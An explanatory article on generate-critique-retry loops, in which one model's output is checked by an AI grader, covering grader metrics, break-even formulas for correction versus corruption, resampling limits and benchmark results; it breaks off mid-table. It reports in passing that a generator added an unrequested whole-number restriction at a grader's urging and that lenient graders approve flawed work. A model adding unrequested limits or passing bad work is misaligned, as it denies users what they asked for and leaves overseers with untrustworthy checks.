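# How well do AI graders catch errors in other models' outputs, and when do critique-and-retry loops help?

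## What is a generate-critique-retry loop?

In a generate-critique-retry loop, one language model produces an output, another checks it, and the first tries again if the check fails. Developers use these loops for customer-service replies, computer code, research briefs and the work of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, lists the loop among the three workflows the company sees most often in production. People still often do the checking, but they are slow and expensive, while a model can read every output.

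In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's support assistant to let her return headphones she bought 41 days ago. The assistant drafts a reply that promises her money back. Before the reply is sent, a second model checks it against the order record and the shop's refund policy, which allows cash refunds for 30 days and store credit for 60. The second model rejects the draft with a note that the purchase is past the cash limit, so the reply may offer only store credit. The assistant rewrites the reply, the second model approves it, and the customer sees only the approved version.

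The loop can also replace a correct first reply with a wrong one. This would happen if the headphones had arrived broken and the second model missed the clause in the policy that gives a full year for faulty goods.

The model that writes the reply is the generator, and the model that checks it is the grader. (Papers also call the grader a judge, evaluator, critic or verifier.) The policy, the order record and anything else that the reply had to respect make up the source material. The grader sends back a report, which can be a pass or fail, a score, or a written list of defects. After a bad report the generator can revise, which means editing its earlier output, or it can resample, which means starting afresh without that output. In outline:

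```
output = generate(task)
for attempt = 1 to limit:
    report = grade(task, source_material, output)
    if report is a pass:
        return output
    if attempt == limit:
        return output, marked "not accepted"
    output = revise(task, output, report)
    # or, when resampling:  output = generate(task)
```

### The design choices

The simplest grader is the generator itself under a new prompt. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. Because such a grader knows nothing the generator doesn't, a model that gets a fact wrong when it writes will probably get it wrong when it checks. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this problem circularity in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback.

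Other developers use a second model for that reason. Rubber Duck, the reviewer inside GitHub's command-line coding assistant, always runs on a different model from the one doing the work, because a different model is less likely to share the same blind spots, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. Since GitHub extended the feature in May 2026 (GitHub, 2026), a Claude model has reviewed the work of GPT models, and GPT-5.5 has reviewed the work of Claude models.

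A grader can also use tools to open the file or fetch the cited page instead of judging from the text alone. Some loops replace the language model grader with a programmatic checker, which is ordinary software, such as a test suite or a word counter, that decides whether an output is correct. It applies the same rule every time, but it covers only what someone has written as a rule, and a failing test shows that something broke but not why. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model can receive accurate tool output and still blame the wrong cause.

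The next part of the loop is the question the grader is asked. Spring's *LLM Response Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a tutorial for developers using the Spring software framework, asks the grader to rate a single answer from 1 to 4, and in its example only a 4 passes. The tutorial justifies the approach by claiming that "evaluation is fundamentally easier than generation". That is an empirical claim, and whether a loop helps depends largely on how far it holds for the task.

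A developer can instead ask the grader to choose the better of two outputs. This works for ranking, but it doesn't show when to stop the loop, since the better output may still be bad. The remaining option is a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader checks one by one. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, which documents a grading feature in the company's agent platform, requires a rubric and recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good".

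The grader's instructions determine what counts as good enough, and the standard is sometimes odd. In the sample code of Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a program can pass only if the grader has no further suggestions. The generator wrote a stack, a simple data structure, and the grader found the code "generally correct" and fast enough but sent it back over error handling, type hints and missing documentation. The generator added all of these. In response to a complaint about "invalid input types", it also made the stack accept only whole numbers, which the task never asked for.

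The grader's reports vary in detail. Madaan and colleagues prompted for feedback that is specific, meaning it identifies the phrase or line at fault, and actionable, meaning it proposes a change. In their example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the feedback identifies the loop as the slow part and supplies the formula n(n+1)/2. Rubber Duck sorts its findings into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and, according to GitHub, the main agent then decides what to do with them. Its report is therefore advisory, whereas the loop in the pseudocode above accepts an output only once the grader passes it.

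Designers must also decide how much of the past the generator sees when it tries again. Self-Refine keeps everything. If x is the task, y₀ the first output, fb₀ the feedback on it, and ‖ means joining texts end to end, the next output is

y₍ₜ₊₁₎ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

where M is the model and p the instruction to refine. The idea is that the model can see its past mistakes and avoid repeating them. Anthropic's 2024 code keeps all earlier outputs but only the latest feedback. Spring's tutorial does something closer to resampling: the new attempt gets the original question and the latest feedback, without the answer that the feedback is about.

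Spring's own demonstration shows why it is useful to know which part of a retry fixed the answer. A fake weather tool returns a random temperature for Paris, which is absurd two times out of three. The grader rejects an answer of −255°C, the generator calls the tool again, the tool happens to return 15°C, and the new answer passes. The second tool call fixed the answer, and the grader's written feedback contributed little. Because the grader saw only the question and the answer, it could not have caught a temperature that was wrong but plausible.

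Finally, the loop needs a rule for when to stop. Self-Refine ran for at most four rounds. Anthropic's 2024 sample code has no limit and runs until the grader returns a pass, which is fine for a demonstration but risky with a grader that always finds something to improve. Spring's code returns the last answer when attempts run out, even though the grader has rejected it. It also logs a warning, but a developer who reads only the output would not know that the answer was rejected.

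### Where the pattern comes from

The cycle of critique and revision was first used to make training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw out harmful answers. They asked the model to criticise its answer against a written principle, picked at random from a short list, and then rewrite it. They repeated this several times and fine-tuned the model on the final rewrites. In a second stage, a model picked the better of two answers, and they used those choices to train another model to supply the reward signal.

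Self-Refine ran the cycle while the model was in use, with no training, and reported gains on most of its seven tasks but almost none on mathematics. Reflexion (2023) split the work among three roles: an actor, an evaluator that scores the actor's trajectory (the full record of its steps and their results), and a third model that turns the score into a written lesson for the next trial. In CRITIC (2023), the model used outside tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, before revising its output.

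Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gave the pattern its common name among developers, "evaluator-optimizer", in December 2024. The post gives two signs that a task suits the loop: the output improves when a person explains what is wrong with it, and a model can give that kind of feedback. A developer can test the first in an afternoon by writing some feedback. The second takes more work to test, because a model's feedback can read like a good reviewer's and still miss the error.

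### Graders in current products

Anthropic's "outcomes" feature, which the documentation describes as a beta, follows the outline closely. A developer writes a task description and a rubric, and the platform starts a grader in its own context window, without access to the conversation in which the agent did the work. The grader returns an explanation of which criteria passed and failed, and the agent tries again, for up to three rounds by default and twenty at most. The result can also be "failed", for instance when the description and the rubric contradict each other.

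Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, published a complete run of a generate-critique-retry loop. The task was to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, covering seven topics, with a short verbatim quotation from every source. After each draft, a new grader with the same model and tools as the writer fetched every cited page, searched it for the quotation and checked whether the passage supported the claim.

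The first draft failed on two topics. It described demand charges (fees for peak power use) without giving a figure, and it took a charging company's net loss from a news article when the rubric required the company's official filing. The writer then found a document on the US securities regulator's website. The grader rejected it because it was a press release attached to a filing, and the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed about thirteen minutes after the start.

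This example is a good demonstration of a grader catching something that a hurried person would miss. But it is a single run, chosen by the vendor, and the rubric spelled out in advance the distinction that led to the second rejection. Nowicki and Bhat describe what happens with a looser rubric: "The default failure mode is a grader that approves everything." A grader asked only to check that the brief covers demand charges can confirm that it has a paragraph on them without ever opening a source.

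Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a lighter design. A user sets a goal, such as getting all tests in a folder to pass, and after each turn a small, fast model judges whether the agent has met it, has not met it yet, or cannot meet it. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this grader reads only the conversation so far and does not run commands or open files, so it depends on what the working agent has run and shown. The same documentation describes a hook that instead runs the user's own script after each turn as a programmatic check.

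Both companies report that their graders help. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that task success rose by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. GitHub reported at Rubber Duck's launch that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. On problems that span three or more files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the reviewer added 3.8%. These are the vendors' own figures, and they measure task completion. Neither announcement gives the share of errors that the grader caught or the share of its flags that were mistaken.

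### Measuring a grader

Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, and careful human reviewers establish that 20 are wrong and 80 are correct. Three graders then mark the same 100 outputs.

| | Passes everything | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Correct outputs flagged (of 80) | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Agreement with the reviewers | 80% | 85% | 80% |
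| Recall | 0% | 30% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 1.25% | 20% |
| Precision | undefined | 86% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 64% | 80% |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the grader flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags as wrong. Precision is the share of its complaints that point at a real error. The strict grader complains 32 times and is right 16 times, so its precision is 50%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of correct outputs that the grader leaves alone. A grader that guesses scores 50%.

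Promoters of model graders like to quote agreement, the share of outputs on which the grader and the reviewers give the same verdict. Spring's tutorial cites research in which models agreed with human judgment up to 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. In the table, the lenient grader reaches 85% agreement but misses 14 of the 20 errors. The strict grader, which finds 16 errors, and the grader that passes everything, which finds none, both reach 80%. Agreement doesn't distinguish these two graders because the 80 correct outputs outweigh the 20 wrong ones.

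The distortion grows as generators improve. If only 5 outputs in 100 are wrong, a grader that passes everything reaches 95% agreement. The strict grader, with the same recall and false-alarm rate as before, stays at 80% and looks much worse. Its precision also drops sharply. It flags 4 of the 5 wrong outputs and 19 of the 95 correct ones, so only about one flag in six is right. A change in the mix of right and wrong outputs does not by itself change recall or the false-alarm rate, although a better generator may leave errors that are harder to spot.

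For long outputs, a grader's measured accuracy depends on whether the evaluation counts wrong outputs or individual errors. A grader that finds one of ten errors in a research report has correctly flagged the report as wrong, but its recall on individual errors is 10%. Even if the generator fixes everything the grader reported, the revised report will still contain nine errors.

In a loop, these rates determine which outputs are accepted and which go back to the generator. If 20 of the 100 outputs are wrong, the lenient grader accepts 93 in the first round, 14 of them wrong. The strict grader accepts 68, 4 of them wrong, and sends back 32, half of which were already correct. Nowicki and Bhat reckon that an overly strict grader merely adds an extra loop. That is true only if the generator can keep a correct answer correct after a false complaint.

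## When does another round raise accuracy?

How much a false complaint lowers accuracy depends on how the generator responds to it and how many outputs were already right. Two rates describe the effect of one round of the loop. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the round makes right, and the corruption rate, g, is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong.

Suppose that a share a of the outputs is right before the round. Afterwards, the right outputs are the ones that stayed right, a(1 − g), plus the wrong ones that the round fixed, (1 − a)c:

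```
next accuracy = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)c
```

The round adds (1 − a)c and takes away ag, so it helps only if the first amount is larger. Solving for a gives the break-even point:

```
a < c / (c + g)
```

This equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of outputs scored before and after a round by the same right-or-wrong rule. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) derived it independently. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) has the same equation, using the terms "recovery rate" and "harm rate".

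Reitich also writes the condition as c > g × a/(1 − a), so the required correction rate rises quickly with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than three times the corruption rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times the corruption rate, so a loop that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

### The grader's part and the generator's part

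If the generator leaves unflagged outputs alone, each rate is a product of two probabilities. A wrong output gets corrected only if the grader flags it and the generator then repairs it, so c is recall times the chance of a repair. A right output becomes wrong only if the grader wrongly flags it and the generator then breaks it, so g is the false-alarm rate times the chance of a break. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the rates in the same way.

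A hypothetical grader has 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. Of the outputs returned to it, the generator fixes half of the wrong ones and breaks 40% of the right ones. The share of all wrong outputs that get fixed is then c = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the share of all right outputs that get broken is g = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.34, or 88.2%.

If 60 of 100 outputs are right, the grader flags 24 of the 40 wrong ones and the generator repairs 12. The grader also flags 6 of the 60 right ones, and the generator breaks 2.4 of them on average. Accuracy rises from 60% to 69.6%. On an easier set of questions, where 90 of 100 outputs are right, the same grader flags 6 of the 10 wrong ones and the generator repairs 3. The grader also flags 9 of the 90 right ones, and the generator breaks 3.6 of them on average. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.4%, although neither the grader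 nor the generator has become worse.

The same arithmetic changes the ranking of the strict and lenient graders from the earlier table, which marked 100 outputs of which 80 were right. On average, this generator would repair 8 of the 16 wrong outputs the strict grader flags and break 6.4 of the 16 right outputs it flags, a net gain of 1.6 right outputs. The lenient grader flags 6 wrong outputs and 1 right one, so the generator would repair 3 and break 0.4, a net gain of 2.6. The ranking depends heavily on the generator. If it broke only 10% of the right outputs sent back to it, the strict grader would gain 6.4 and the lenient grader 2.9.

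Whether higher recall or fewer false alarms helps more therefore depends on the starting accuracy. When that is 60%, raising recall from 60% to 80% increases accuracy after one round from 69.6% to 73.6%, while halving the false-alarm rate increases it only to 70.8%. When starting accuracy is 90%, halving the false-alarm rate helps more, giving 91.2% compared with 90.4% for the same increase in recall.

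In *Grounded verification*, frontier models already knew nearly all the physical constants tested, and correction did slightly more harm than good. The paper also explains how recall can rise without any gain in accuracy. If the generator never learned an obscure fact, it has almost no chance of repairing an error that is flagged without the correct value.

### Repeated rounds

At the break-even point, gains and losses cancel and accuracy stops moving. Every round shrinks the distance to that point by the same factor, 1 − c − g, which is 0.66 in the example. With L for the break-even point and a₀ for the starting accuracy, accuracy after t rounds is

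```
L − (1 − c − g)^t × (L − a₀)
```

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and showed that the starting accuracy doesn't affect the accuracy the loop eventually approaches. A generator that starts at 60% and one that starts at 90% both approach 88.2% if their rates are the same.

That holds for a loop that grades every output again in every round, including those that have already passed. The loop in the earlier pseudocode stops at the first pass, so only flagged outputs go round again, and the results differ:

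| Accuracy after | Grade everything again, from 60% | Grade everything again, from 90% | Stop at first pass, from 60% | Stop at first pass, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 69.6% | 89.4% | 69.6% | 89.4% |
| 2 rounds | 75.9% | 89.0% | 73.3% | 91.0% |
| 3 rounds | 80.1% | 88.7% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| Many rounds | 88.2% | 88.2% | 75.2% | 92.0% |

The break-even rule still applies, but to the accuracy of the outputs that enter the round. When accuracy starts at 90%, 15 outputs go back for revision and 8.4 of them (56%) are right afterwards. This is well below the break-even point of 88.2%, so a second round on these outputs alone helps. When accuracy starts at 60%, stopping early hurts because the 16 wrong outputs that the grader passed in the first round are never checked again.

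### Resampling with the same grader

When the loop resamples, a false alarm can't lead the generator to spoil a good answer by editing it. It throws the answer away and pays for another draw. Suppose that the generator answers a question rightly with probability p. With f for the false-alarm rate and r for recall, each draw is right and accepted with probability p(1 − f), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

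```
p(1 − f) / [ p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r) ]
```

With the same grader as before, the formula gives 77.1% for p = 0.6 and 95.3% for p = 0.9. It does not depend on the number of retries, so an answer accepted on the tenth draw is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. More retries do leave fewer questions without an accepted answer (2.7% after three draws at p = 0.6).

Resampling also has no break-even accuracy. The formula multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − f)/(1 − r), which is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 here. As long as recall exceeds the false-alarm rate (equivalently, balanced accuracy is above 50%), accepted answers are more likely to be right than unchecked ones at any p.

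In the example, resampling also beats the revision loop that stops at the first pass, by 77.1% to 75.2% and by 95.3% to 92.0%. It does better because a fresh draw is right 60% or 90% of the time, while the revised outputs are right only 52% or 56%. A generator that made better use of the reports could reverse this result.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far retries can raise accuracy on two sets of short programming tasks. The original unit tests accepted or rejected each program, and a much larger hidden set of tests checked whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models got more wrong programs past the original tests than stronger ones. Even with unlimited retries, many of the weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

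The checker in that study had no false alarms, so missed errors alone produced the ceiling. (Stroebl and colleagues call a missed error a "false positive", because the checker wrongly returns a pass.) The study's models are old now, but its argument doesn't depend on them. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a checker with both kinds of error on grade-school maths problems. With an 8% rate of wrong passes and a 15% rate of wrong rejections, the share of problems solved levelled off at 94.4%, and raising the budget by half didn't change it. With a perfect checker, the share reached 99.0%.

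### Where the assumptions fail

The resampling ceiling assumes that all questions are equally hard. If half are easy (p = 0.95) and half are hard (p = 0.25), the average p is still 60%, but the ceiling drops from 77.1% to 70.3%. The answers the grader accepts are right 77% of the time on the first draw, 60% on the second and 49% on the third. Accuracy falls because the grader has already accepted answers to most of the easy questions by the later draws.

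Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts, since the tasks that remained were mostly hard. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computing is free. At a high enough ratio of harm to benefit, the best number was zero.

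Some outputs are also harder to correct than others. Those still wrong after three rounds are mostly ones the generator can't repair, so the correction rate falls as the loop goes on.

The formulas also assume that each verdict is independent, so an error the grader misses once has a 60% chance of being caught next time. But a grader with 60% recall may instead catch the same 60% of errors every time and always miss the rest. With no false alarms and 60 of 100 answers correct at the start, the two-rate model predicts that accuracy will approach 100% over repeated rounds. If the grader always misses the same 16 of the 40 errors, though, accuracy cannot exceed 84%.

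*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models this by tracking detectable and blind errors separately. It assumes the blind region stays fixed, which the paper calls its least realistic assumption. A revision may well turn a blind error into a detectable one, or the reverse.

Asking the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict removes random mistakes, but it can backfire by making systematic mistakes certain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) constructs an example in which 60% of wrong answers each pass on three calls out of four, and the other 40% pass on one call in twenty. The grader accepts 90% of right answers however often it is asked. If 40% of all answers are right (p = 0.4), then 56.1% of accepted answers are right after a single call. With a large number of votes, only 50.0% are, because the wrong answers that pass on most calls are now always accepted.

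Finally, the rates may change from round to round. If they are constant and c + g is below 1, accuracy moves steadily towards its limit and never passes it. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) found a different pattern in repairs to code that sets up servers and networks. The average pass rate on security checks reached 83.1% after three rounds, peaked at 83.4% after four and then fell to 82.6%, a small drop that constant rates would not produce. The rate at which a repair step made a passing check fail rose from 22.8% in the first step to 29.5% in the third.

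A developer also can't assume that the rates will hold for a better generator. In Li's comparison of older models, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2025), the more accurate model fixed 16.7% of its errors and the less accurate one fixed 26.8%. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to fix. If so, a loop loses value faster than the formula suggests as the generator improves, because c falls while a rises. Changing the prompt can also shift both rates at once. In *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025), Yang's group found that prompts that made a model better at fixing wrong answers could also make it more likely to abandon right ones, and vice versa.

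### How well does the model predict real results?

The one-round equation is an identity, so it always fits the data used to calculate its rates. It can only be tested by using those rates to predict accuracy on new questions or in later rounds.

Measuring the rates requires paired results, which give each output's score before and after the round. Totals aren't enough, as Reitich shows with an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 to correct its own answers to 200 maths problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. The loop could have broken 8 right answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 wrong ones, and the totals would be the same.

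Reitich's own experiments used small open-weight models and generated arithmetic problems. One model solved 500 problems, then solved them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. Fixed and broken answers can be counted here just as they are after a critique, although the model saw a solution instead. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it fixed 32 of 81 wrong answers and broke 114 of 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. At those rates, the second round would break even at a starting accuracy of about 59%, far below Llama's. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

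Reitich then estimated the rates on two batches of problems and predicted the accuracy on a third. For the reversed pair, the overall prediction was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of easy and hard problems stayed the same. When he reweighted the third batch to include only one difficulty level, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut that to 3.8. A developer can use rates measured on last month's requests for similar requests, but should distrust them if the requests have become harder.

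Whether a step is predicted to raise or lower accuracy can matter more than the predicted size of the change. When Llama saw Mistral's solutions, the estimated rates predicted a loss at every level of difficulty. Skipping the step kept accuracy at 84.9%, while including it lowered accuracy to 64.9%.

Final accuracy is harder to predict when the steps differ. Reitich added a second step, in which a Qwen model checked Mistral's revised answers and replaced those it judged wrong. He multiplied the rates of the two steps to predict the final accuracy on new problems. With one set of rates for all problems, the prediction was off by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of problem reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.

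Yang and colleagues tested the formula for repeated rounds on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the results of five actual rounds. The curves look close, but the evidence is mostly plots and the main results give no average error. For Llama 3 8B, the two rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. When the researchers planted starting answers to set initial accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, accuracy converged to the same value each time, as the theory predicts.

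This is good support, but only for loops without a grader's report. The prompt asked the question again and showed the model only its previous answer. The theory covers single questions, each with its own rates and limit, and the formula for a whole dataset works only if the averages stay steady. Yang and colleagues leave loops with outside feedback to later work.

Liu and Meng tested the break-even rule on seven newer models, with each model revising its own answers on three reasoning datasets. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that did not lose accuracy all had corruption rates below 0.5%.

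That boundary is a pattern in their data. The theory doesn't predict that specific value, since the break-even point also depends on accuracy and the correction rate, but it does make such a low boundary plausible. At 95% accuracy, a corruption rate of 0.5% already requires a correction rate of 9.5% to break even.

Liu and Meng also deliberately lowered the corruption rate by prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first. The rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. (If 2% is the rate per round, one round can lower accuracy by at most 2 points, so the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds.) This is better evidence than a comparison between models, because the model stayed the same. Without corruption, the loop no longer lowered accuracy, but it corrected hardly any wrong answers.

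### Two controls for a fair test

A typical evaluation compares the first output with the output after the critique-and-retry loop. A gain in accuracy shows that the whole procedure helped, but not whether the grader contributed.

A second pass can improve an answer even without a critique, so one control is to have the generator revise without one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that revision without outside feedback beat the first answer on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. Without this control, researchers would credit such a gain to the critique.

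The second pass can also make answers worse, and the control shows that too. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, it broke 100, so the added material accounts for 72 more broken programs than revising alone. Since all 357 programs were already correct, the experiment can't show how many broken programs the same material would have helped to fix.

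The other control is resampling with the same number of model calls. After each rejection, the generator starts over without seeing the written critique. If this does as well as the loop, the critique helped no more than a pass-or-fail verdict would have. Resampling would probably do as well in Spring's weather demonstration, where a second random tool call fixed the answer.

In the running example, one revision after a rejection raises accuracy from 60% to 69.6%, but lowers it from 90% to 89.4%. One fresh draw after a rejection uses the same number of calls and raises accuracy to 72.0% and 94.5%, respectively. But the fresh-draw figures assume that all questions are equally difficult. With the half-easy, half-hard mix, a fresh draw raises accuracy from 60% to only 65.9%, because most rejected answers belong to hard questions. If the revision loop still reached 69.6% there, its reports would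 be worth generating. Finding out which case applies requires running the comparison.

Both controls should start from the best first answer the developer can get. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, examines whether correction improves the best possible initial responses. In the two-rate model with c = 0.30 and g = 0.04, a loop adds 9.6 points to the accuracy of a generator that scores 60% because of a careless prompt. If a better prompt alone raises the generator to 90%, adding the same loop lowers its accuracy by 0.6 points.

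## How many errors do graders find in single answers, proofs and programs?

The break-even rule depends on the grader's recall and false-alarm rate. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) tested twelve models on errors that language models had made on their own, such as faulty reasoning or a statement that contradicts the supplied text. Fourteen experts spent 90 hours establishing which responses were wrong. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest models, had very low recall, and all twelve did much worse than people.

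Models trained specifically to criticise did better. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. On code with errors that a model had made naturally, people preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. But the critics invented bugs too. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so the contractors mainly helped by filtering out false alarms.

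### Hard mathematics, step by step

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether graders can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its problems range from grade-school to olympiad level, and most have a single short answer. Graders that did well on it could still fail on harder material. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to score mathematical steps got 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench, but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*, a newer benchmark by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025). Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

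The newer benchmark contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for more than a short final answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 780 steps (42%) were wrong.

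Pandit and colleagues tabulate two averages of the same two rates, which are the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps flagged. If A is the arithmetic mean and H the harmonic mean, the rates are

```
A ± √(A × (A − H))
```

For GPT-5, this gives 86.5 ± 7.8. The graders were better at accepting right steps than at flagging wrong ones, so the lower value is recall. The same calculation for other models gives:

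| Grader | Wrong steps flagged (recall) | Right steps flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% |

The weakest graders have the lowest false-alarm rates because they pass almost everything. GPT-4.1 misses about six of every seven wrong steps.

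Judging a whole solution is easier than finding its first error, since flagging any step is enough to reject it. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 89.7% on whole solutions, but 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step and 76.7% when it labeled every step and the first one it marked wrong was used. A grader can therefore reject a wrong proof by flagging a correct step. That does no harm in a loop that samples a new solution, but a generator that revises the old one will start by changing the correct step.

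### Full proofs

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested newer graders on olympiad proofs that models had written and human experts had marked. The graders, which included the frontier models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no marking scheme or reference solution. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

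The small models did worse than the frontier models almost entirely because they missed more flawed proofs. Their miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The small models also gave different verdicts more often when asked about the same proof three times.

The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. With a prompt that required strict step-by-step checking, most graders caught nearly every flawed proof but also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3% with this prompt. Near-perfect recall is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, because a grader that rejects everything also finds every error. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Its grading procedure cut wrong acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5,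 but wrong rejections rose and overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

Partial credit is harder to get right. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors that should lose particular marks in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gave 48 flawed proofs, each with a human grade from 0 to 7. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, two human experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 even with the marking scheme and a reference solution, and the best reached only 0.53 without them.

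The direction of the graders' mistakes shows whether they are too lenient or too strict, although agreement on marks doesn't measure the share of errors they catch. Each grader had the marking scheme, and its final grade was the most common one from 16 attempts. On average, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 marks too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash was too strict, giving 0.6 marks too few.

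*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, is more positive. It calls automated proof grading accurate, based on a comparison of grades for the 2026 olympiad before and after human review. The conclusions may differ partly because these solutions contained models' natural errors rather than errors planted in a correct proof. They may also differ because the reviewers started from existing grades. If they saw the automated grade first, they may have kept it in doubtful cases where they would otherwise have chosen another.

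Researchers also disagree about cheap graders. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open-weight models matched frontier models on pass-or-fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. But *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three smaller or cheaper graders, including gpt-oss-120B, and found each either too inaccurate or biased towards the proofs of certain models. In the first study, the best grader changed between samples and benchmarks. A developer who wants to use a cheap grader should test the candidates on proofs from the generator that the loop will use.

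### Code review against known bugs

With code, researchers can test graders on bugs that developers have already confirmed and fixed. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that each introduced a known bug, drawn from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the projects accepted the changes, and the other half were found only afterwards.

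An AI reviewer received the repository and the change, with no hint that there was a bug, and wrote a list of comments ranked by severity. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash then voted on whether any comment described the known bug. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own on 40 reviews. The table shows the share of known bugs found:

| Reviewer | Comments per review | Caught before merging: first comment | Caught before merging: top five | Missed before merging: first comment | Missed before merging: top five |
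|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6–3.2 | 33.0% | 43.0% | 17.6% | 23.0% |
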